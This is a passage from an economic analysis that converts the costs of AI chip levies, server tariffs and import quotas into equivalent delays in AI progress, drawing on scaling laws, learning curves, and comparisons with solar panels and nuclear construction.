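A developer would recover that loss in three weeks mainly by spending more, because cheaper chips would make up only a small part of it in that time. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth in training compute, measured in logarithms. According to Epoch AI, spending on computing is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which means their budgets grow by 10% in 32 and 25 days respectively. Either company could avoid the loss of computing by bringing forward about a month's budget growth, if it could raise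 the money and find the chips. Finding chips may be possible even when supply is tight, because the leading developers could outbid other users. Epoch AI estimates that these developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

The growth in training compute may slow down. The duration of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI estimates that this accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. It expects runs to reach about nine months in around 2027, beyond which a longer run is probably not worthwhile. If runs stop getting longer and nothing else makes up the difference, a 10% price rise would cause a delay of four to five weeks instead of three.

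#### From less computing to a weaker model

A scaling law shows how little the model itself would suffer. Such a law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from the model's size and the amount of training text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted a well-known law from 2022 to data on 240 training runs and obtained

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ *N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43 ÷ *D*<sup>0.3658</sup>

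where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations. With 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the lowest loss comes from a model of about 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, and it is 1.8643. With 9.1% less computing, the lowest loss is 1.8651, an increase of 0.04%.

The 2022 experiments behind this formula used models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to a run of this size is a long extrapolation. It is also hard to tell from a loss figure what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a more practical measure. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Among models trained with the same method, the score rises by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural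 logarithm of training compute. A 9.1% cut therefore lowers it by

0.168 × ln(1.10) = 0.016

This loss is about one thirty-fifth of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The best models have improved by 0.55 points a year, so the loss equals 11 days of progress. The 0.168 is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, with values from 0.12 to 0.20. Combining that range with the uncertainty in the rate of progress gives a loss of 6 to 15 days.

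The delay in capability is about half the 22-day delay in computing because algorithms improve too. Ho and colleagues estimate that scores would rise by about 0.3 points a year even if the computing used for training stayed constant, so a developer can make up for some of the missing computing with better methods.

But developers also need computing for the experiments that lead to better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes this into account. It measures ability by the time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If algorithms stay the same, 1% more training compute lengthens it by about 0.45%. A 9.1% cut in training compute shortens it by 4.2%, which is 13 days of progress.

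In their full model, progress in algorithms depends on the computing available for experiments, so the time horizon eventually grows in proportion to computing. OpenAI's computing for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. A lasting 9.1% cut in computing would therefore eventually shorten the time horizon by about 9%, or roughly four weeks of progress. The model assumes that computing, not the number of researchers, limits experiments, and that AI systems won't speed up research enough to overcome that limit. So a reasonable estimate is 11 to 13 days for the immediate effect and three to four weeks for the lasting effect.

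These figures are all for a single price rise. A rule that slowed the growth of computing would do much more damage. Suppose growth fell from a factor of 5 a year to a factor of 4. After three years, developers would have about half the computing they would otherwise have had. They would be five months behind, and the gap would keep growing. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a longer delay using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their forecast, AI can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.

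### When prices are flat or rising

If the price isn't falling, *g* is zero or negative and there is no delay equivalent. This was the case for rents in most of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. With that trend, the formula gives about minus six weeks for a 10% rise, because the market would have raised rents by 10% in six weeks anyway. A renter would still have to pay for both increases.

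In that situation, it is better to report the rise in per cent and in dollars, and to compare it with the usual movements of the same price. If chips become 10% more expensive and owners pass on the cost, rents rise by about 9%. The table compares this rise with recent movements, using figures from SemiAnalysis, 정 and EconoTimes' reports on weekly rents and on advertised rates.

| Movement or difference | Size |
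|---|---|
| Effect on rents of a 10% rise in chip prices | +9% |
| H100, week to 28 November 2026 | +2.1% |
| B200, same week | +4.7% |
| B300, same week | −5.7% |
| H200, same week | +14.7% |
| H100, early August to early September 2026 | +22% |
| H100, advertised rent compared with transactions, mid-October 2026 | +29% |
| H100 on one-year contracts, October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |

A 9% rise would be hard to detect in such data, but it would still cost money, because market movements can reverse while the rule remains in force. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s around the clock at the late-November rent of $2.95 pays $25.8 million a year, and a 9% rise would add $2.3 million a year.

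Rents also don't reflect all of a shortage's effects on customers. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left. A company in that position cares more about finding any chips at all than about a 9% difference in price.

A price rise can still be converted into a delay as a forecast for after the shortage. If rents went back to following the 49%-a-year trend in the purchase price of computing, a 9% rise would equal a delay of 2.6 months. The figure needs to be given with that condition, because nobody knows when the shortage will end.

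### A worked case: a 25% tariff on servers

Suppose the United States ends the exemption for data centres and charges 25% on imported servers and the chips in them. Companies import about 80% of this equipment. If American buyers pay the whole duty, the average price of a server rises by

80% × 25% = 20%

The matching trend is the performance per dollar of hardware. No good series exists for whole servers, so the chip trend has to stand in for it, on the assumption that the rest of the server improves at the same pace. At the long-run rate of 40% a year, the delay is

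ln(1.20) ÷ ln(1.40) = 0.182 ÷ 0.336 = 0.54 years

or 6.5 months. Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% a year gives 4.3 to 7.1 months.

If sellers bear three-quarters of the duty, as in the earlier example of a fixed worldwide supply of chips, server prices rise by only 5%, and the delay at 40% a year is 1.7 months.

The effect on others depends on the cost shares. If servers make up 60% of a data centre's yearly cost, computing becomes 12% more expensive, and tokens sold at a 40% gross margin become 7.2% more expensive. The table assumes that each seller in the chain raises its price only by its extra cost.

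| Who pays | Trend | Delay if US buyers pay all of the duty | Delay if they pay a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of servers | Hardware, 40% a year (36–66%) | 6.5 months (4.3–7.1) | 1.7 months (1.2–1.9) |
| Developers with a fixed training budget | Training compute, 5 times a year | 26 days | 7 days |
| Customers who buy tokens | Tokens, 5 to 10 times cheaper a year | 11–16 days | 3–4 days |

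The tariff could cost developers a lot of money even though it would delay them only briefly. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Buying the same amount at prices 12% higher would have cost another $0.8 billion.

The delay for server buyers depends on three uncertain inputs. It varies by a factor of 1.6 across Epoch AI's interval, and by a factor of almost four with the share of the duty that buyers pay. The starting date matters most. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, buyers would have needed 21 months to recover from a 20% price rise that began in the first quarter of 2023, but only three months from one that began at the end of 2024.

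The most important assumption is therefore that chips improve at their average rate in the months after the tariff begins. If they do, and buyers pay the full duty, the tariff delays server buyers by about four to seven months. If the next generation arrives late, or costs as much per unit of speed as Blackwell, the delay could be well over a year.

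## Costs that falling prices do not cancel

A delay of a few months can still be expensive. The delay equivalent measures how long buyers wait for a given price, but not what they pay in the meantime, which of their rivals escape the rule, or whether the rule slows the fall in prices.

### The same trend without the rule

Suppose a permanent levy makes AI chips 10% more expensive, buyers pay all of it, and performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. The table shows how the price of computing that costs $100 today changes over time.

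| | Today | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the levy | $100 | $67 | $45 | $30 | $13.60 |
| With the levy | $110 | $74 | $50 | $33 | $15.00 |

After 2.9 months, the price with the levy is back to $100, but without the levy it would be $91. The price with the levy is always 10% higher than it would otherwise be, and it reaches any given level 2.9 months later.

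The gap in dollars shrinks from $10 today to $1.40 after five years, but buyers use the lower prices to get more computing, and the levy's yearly bill depends on their total spending. NVIDIA took in $107.6 billion from data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $430 billion at a yearly rate. A 10% levy on those sales would cost $43 billion a year if customers kept buying the same amount.

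Capital spending gives a similar figure. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about 65% of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking. If that share held for all five companies, they would spend about $540 billion on such equipment, and a 10% levy on it would cost $54 billion. This estimate is probably a little high, because Amazon also builds warehouses.

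The bill would grow even as computing got cheaper. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the research firm TrendForce's forecast that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 60% in 2027. If spending on chips grew as fast, the $43 billion would become $69 billion, while the price of a unit of computing fell by a third. The forecast could be wrong. Phillips reports that business spending on tokens was flat in August and September, although token use kept rising.

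### What the delay is worth

The best reply is that $43 billion a year, or a three-month delay, may be small compared with what the rule achieves. Judging that requires estimates of how much the delay matters and how much the rule's benefit is worth.

If chips are available, a company that doesn't want to wait 2.9 months can pay the extra 10% and have the same computing now, so the delay can't cost it more than that.

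The cost to society can be lower or higher than the cost to buyers. The government can spend the money from a levy or use it to cut other taxes, whereas a rule that required $43 billion of extra parts would use up $43 billion of labour and materials. Both rules would have the same delay equivalent. But a levy also stops some purchases. With a demand elasticity of 1.3, the figure used earlier for computers and phones, a 10% price rise would reduce chip sales by about 12%. At NVIDIA's gross margin of 74.8%, the unsold chips would have sold for $50 billion a year and cost less than $13 billion to make, so the loss would be more than $37 billion a year. During a shortage there might be no such loss, because other customers would buy the chips.

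The benefit is much harder to value. Suppose a rule is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, roughly a third of a year's US output. A rule that costs $43 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.43 percentage points. The location checks described earlier, at about $15 million a year, would need to lower it by only 0.00015 percentage points. Nobody knows how much either rule would reduce the risk.

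People also disagree about whether a delay is harmful, and they can't settle that by looking at chip prices. Someone who expects AI to speed up medical research will count a three-month delay as a serious harm, while someone who thinks AI is advancing faster than researchers can make it safe may count it as a benefit.

### Rivals who don't pay

If a rule covers only some buyers, their rivals get the same falling prices without paying the extra 10%, so the covered buyers remain at a disadvantage for as long as the rule lasts.

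But buyers already face very different costs. The first four rows of the table use the H100 break-even rent from the earlier example, and the last two compare chips by purchase price per unit of speed, using Epoch AI's data.

| Disadvantage | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Paying 10% more for servers | 9% |
| Paying 16 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity instead of 8 | 10% |
| Paying 15% for capital instead of 7% | 20% |
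| Selling 60% of a chip's hours instead of 80% | 33% |
| Buying Nvidia's GB300 instead of getting a TPU v6e at Google's cost | About 150% |
| Being limited to the H20 when others can buy the GB300 | About 600% |

A 10% levy therefore matters about as much as a doubling of the electricity price, and much less than access to better chips. It is also small beside chip sellers' margins. By Epoch AI's estimate, the components of AI chips cost about $52 billion in 2025, while buyers spent about $196 billion on the chips. A 10% levy would have added $20 billion to a gap of more than $140 billion. (The spending figure includes a few Chinese chips that the component figure leaves out.)

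A new cost difference can do harm even where companies' costs already differ, since a company that already pays too much for capital may not survive an added cost of 9%. The risk is greatest for companies that rent out computing, because their customers can often move work to a data centre in another country. A developer whose model is better than its rivals' faces less risk, because its customers have a reason to stay.

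The effect on competition between countries would be small at present. The United States accounted for $67.9 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, 8.7 times China's $7.8 billion, according to IDC (2026). If American buyers had paid 10% more for equipment on the same budget, they would still have got 7.9 times as much as China, assuming both countries otherwise paid the same prices. Chinese buyers in fact get less for their money because of export limits.

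A levy can also put small companies at a disadvantage, even if large ones pay the same rate. CSIS's commentary *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* warned that a 100% chip tariff could make servers 50% to 75% more expensive. When it was written, the four largest cloud companies planned to spend $350 billion a year. The commentary expected large companies to absorb the increase from their cash reserves for a while, and small laboratories to lose access to the most advanced computing.

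The big companies now have less spare cash to pay a levy. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (the cash left over after capital spending) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. They plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. If 65% of that goes on servers and networking, a 10% levy on this equipment would cost them about $47 billion, or three-quarters of their free cash flow. They could still borrow more easily than a start-up.

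### A higher price or a slower fall

The discussion so far assumes that the rule doesn't change how fast prices fall. A rule that slows the fall costs buyers less at first than a one-time price rise, but far more later. The table compares a one-time 10% rise with a drop in the yearly gain from 49% to 40%, and shows how much more buyers pay in each case than they would without the rule.

| Time since the rule began | One-time rise: extra price | One-time rise: delay | Slower trend: extra price | Slower trend: delay |
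|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 2.9 months | 6% | 1.9 months |
| 3 years | 10% | 2.9 months | 21% | 5.6 months |
| 5 years | 10% | 2.9 months | 37% | 9.4 months |
| 10 years | 10% | 2.9 months | 86% | 19 months |

The slower trend becomes the worse of the two when the gap between the growth rates has added up to 10%:

*t* = ln(1.10) ÷ (ln 1.49 − ln 1.40) = 0.0953 ÷ 0.0623 = 1.53 years

For about the first eighteen months, buyers would pay less under the slower fall in prices than under the one-time rise. After that they would pay more, and about three years from the start the extra costs would cancel the earlier savings, if buyers would otherwise have spent the same amount every year. With spending growing as it is now, that would happen sooner.

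It would be hard to tell from price data that a rule had caused a change from 49% to 40%. The change lies well inside Epoch AI's interval for the trend, and the timing of a new chip generation could hide it for years.

### How much learning depends on sales

A rule could slow progress by reducing sales, if manufacturers learn from what they produce. Engineers find better methods, waste less material and design better machines. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets out this reasoning and gives the Ford Model T as a car whose cost followed the pattern closely. Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft, turns it into a formula:

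cost = *a* × *X*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *X* is cumulative output (everything produced so far), *a* is a constant, and *b* measures how strongly costs respond to it. Each doubling of *X* reduces the cost by a fraction 1 − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated *b* for 51 products, including transistors, memory chips and solar panels, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

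No such estimate seems to exist for AI chips, but a rough one is possible. If output and cost both change at steady rates, *b* is the log rate of price decline divided by the log rate of growth in cumulative output. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative output grows at the same pace, *b* is 0.399 ÷ 0.916, or about 0.44. The last column of the table shows how costs change if a levy permanently reduces sales by 12%.

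| Product | *b* | Fall in cost per doubling of output | Effect of 12% lower sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | +11% |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.68 | 38% | +9% |
| AI chips, rough estimate | 0.44 | 26% | +6% |
| Solar panels | 0.38 | 23% | +5% |

Lost learning could thus add more than half as much again to a 10% levy. And it wouldn't stop there, because higher costs reduce sales further, which slows learning again. If *p* is the final price relative to the price without a levy, and ε is the elasticity of demand, then

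*p* = 1.10<sup>1 ÷ (1 − *b* × ε)</sup>

With *b* at 0.435 and an elasticity (ε) of 0.5, the final price is 13% higher and the delay is 2.9 months. With an elasticity of 1.3, the price is 25% higher and the delay is 6.6 months. For a product like the transistor, *b* × ε would be greater than 1 and the formula would give no answer, which limits how far it can be relied on.

Even this larger rise is a one-time change. If sales are 12% lower but still grow 2.5-fold a year, cumulative output soon grows at its old rate, so costs fall at their old rate. To reduce the yearly gain from 49% to 40%, a rule would have to slow the growth of output from 2.5-fold to about 2.2-fold a year. A levy that stays at 10% wouldn't do that, but a levy that rises every year or a cap on how many chips manufacturers can sell might.

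All this assumes that output causes the fall in cost, which is difficult to show. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well several formulas would have predicted later costs for 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, but a plain exponential decline over time did almost as well, because output usually grows exponentially too. Either output or time could therefore account for the fall. If costs fall with time regardless of output, lower sales would not slow the fall. Lafond and colleagues add that falling costs can also raise output, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

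Wartime production makes it possible to separate the two, because orders rose for military reasons, not because prices had fallen. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a study of American military products in the Second World War, which found that growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same is true of AI chips, *b* is about 0.22, and a 10% levy raises the final price by 11% to 14%.

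Two other findings suggest that the effect would be small. Pillai (2013) found that progress in microprocessors came largely from the companies that make chipmaking equipment. These companies sell to makers of all kinds of chips, so lower sales of AI chips would reduce their experience by less than 12%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found that memory-chip makers learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, although they learned three times as much from a chip of their own as from a competitor's. If a levy in one country moves sales to another, most of the learning therefore continues.

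In the 2026 shortage, a modest levy would hardly reduce output or leave NVIDIA short of money for research. If NVIDIA bore the whole 10% levy, it would lose about $10 billion of its $77.5 billion quarterly operating income. The remainder would still be more than seven times its quarterly operating expenses, which include research. A start-up that hopes to compete with NVIDIA has no such profits to absorb the levy, and losing a few such start-ups could affect the price trend more than lower sales at NVIDIA would.

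### Limits on quantity

A levy lets anyone who needs a chip badly enough get it by paying more, but a quota does not. Falling prices make a quota more costly to buyers.

Suppose a country may import only as much AI computing each year as it did in the year before the rule. At first the quota costs nothing, because it allows everything buyers want. Demand then grows, partly because computing gets cheaper. The table is based on the assumption that purchases would grow 2.5-fold a year without the quota, in line with worldwide sales. The quota's price equivalent is the multiple of the normal price at which buyers would want only as much as the quota allows.

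| Time since the quota began | Share of wanted computing that buyers get | Price equivalent, elasticity 1.3 | Price equivalent, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 1 year | 40% | 2.0× | 6.3× |
| 2 years | 16% | 4.1× | 39× |

The price equivalent of a quota depends so much on the date and the elasticity that a single number is nearly useless. The method also stops working when a limit is far below what people want. A 39-fold price increase, for example, is not a forecast, because few buyers could pay that much. A complete ban has no price equivalent unless one uses the price smugglers charge.

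A quota on the number of chips is looser than a quota on computing power, because each new generation of chips does more work per chip. But if a rule also caps the performance of each chip, as the export limits that led to the H20 did, buyers can't get around the quota by buying more powerful chips.

Long waits for a licence fall between a levy and a quota. At a gain of 49% a year, a six-month wait is equivalent to a 22% price rise by the earlier method, but this leaves out the cost of idle facilities. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, costs other than servers and electricity come to about $2.8 billion a year. If the building is ready and the servers arrive six months late, the owner spends about $1.4 billion more on an empty data centre. An unpredictable wait is worse because the owner can't schedule construction around it.

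Governments can make the cost of a quota visible by letting companies trade permits. The permit price then shows what the limit costs the last buyer, much as a levy does. If the quota is meant to limit the amount of computing, the lost computing is both a cost and the intended result, and the remaining question is whether the benefit is worth the cost.

### Solar panels and nuclear plants

An industry's costs can rise or fall under government rules. Solar panels kept getting cheaper despite tariffs, while American nuclear plants became more expensive as safety rules tightened.

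In 2018 the United States put a 30% tariff on imported solar panels, on top of earlier duties on Chinese panels. The tariff fell to 15% by 2021. In Lafond and colleagues' data, panel prices had fallen about 11% a year over four decades (a log rate of 0.121). At that rate, a 30% price increase takes 2.2 years to offset. For AI chips, the same increase would take eight months to offset if computing per dollar grew 49% a year.

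Solar panel prices in the United States kept falling but stayed well above world prices. In early 2024 American buyers paid roughly 30 cents per watt, while panels sold for about 11 cents on the world market. Tariffs were only one cause of the gap, because the United States had also blocked imports that it linked to forced labour, and Chinese factories were producing far more than they could sell. Still, a buyer who looked only at the falling American price would have missed most of the cost.

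Making solar panels domestically could also have a lasting effect on prices. *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) modelled a future in which domestic manufacturers supply a growing share of each country's panels. In the model, prices in 2030 were 20% to 25% higher than with global supply chains, a difference equal to 18 to 22 months of the usual decline. The paper also estimated that global supply chains had already saved the United States, Germany and China $67 billion, according to George Washington University's *Global Collaboration Saved Countries $67 Billion in Solar Panel Production Costs*.

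Solar panels resemble chips in the ways that matter most for learning: factories make both in huge numbers, ship them around the world and improve them with each generation. The main difference is the American share of the market. The United States installed only about a tenth of the world's new solar capacity in 2018, so its tariff could hardly slow progress elsewhere. But the country accounts for three-quarters of the world's spending on AI infrastructure, by IDC's figures, so an American levy on chips would affect most of the demand that pays for new designs.

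Nuclear construction costs rose instead of falling. American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, before interest and in 2010 dollars. Those begun about five years later cost $1,800 to $2,500, an increase of more than 20% a year. When costs are rising, a regulation's cost can't be expressed as an equivalent delay, because there is no price decline to offset it.

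Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to regulation. Safety rules changed during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. But a team led by researchers at MIT found that more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In South Korea, where builders repeated a few standard designs, costs fell slowly instead.

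Builders assemble each nuclear reactor on site over many years and complete only a few, so they have few chances to learn and pay a lot of interest when work stops. A chipmaker, by contrast, can spread the cost of a new safety feature over millions of identical units. But both face the risk that requirements may change partway through a project. A major change to a chip's design takes two to three years, so a government that revised its security requirements every year could keep manufacturers redesigning the same product.

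The data centre that houses the chips is closer to the nuclear case, because it is a construction project that depends on local permits, electricians and a grid connection. About 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes into data centres rather than servers or networks, and the 49% trend does not make that part cheaper.
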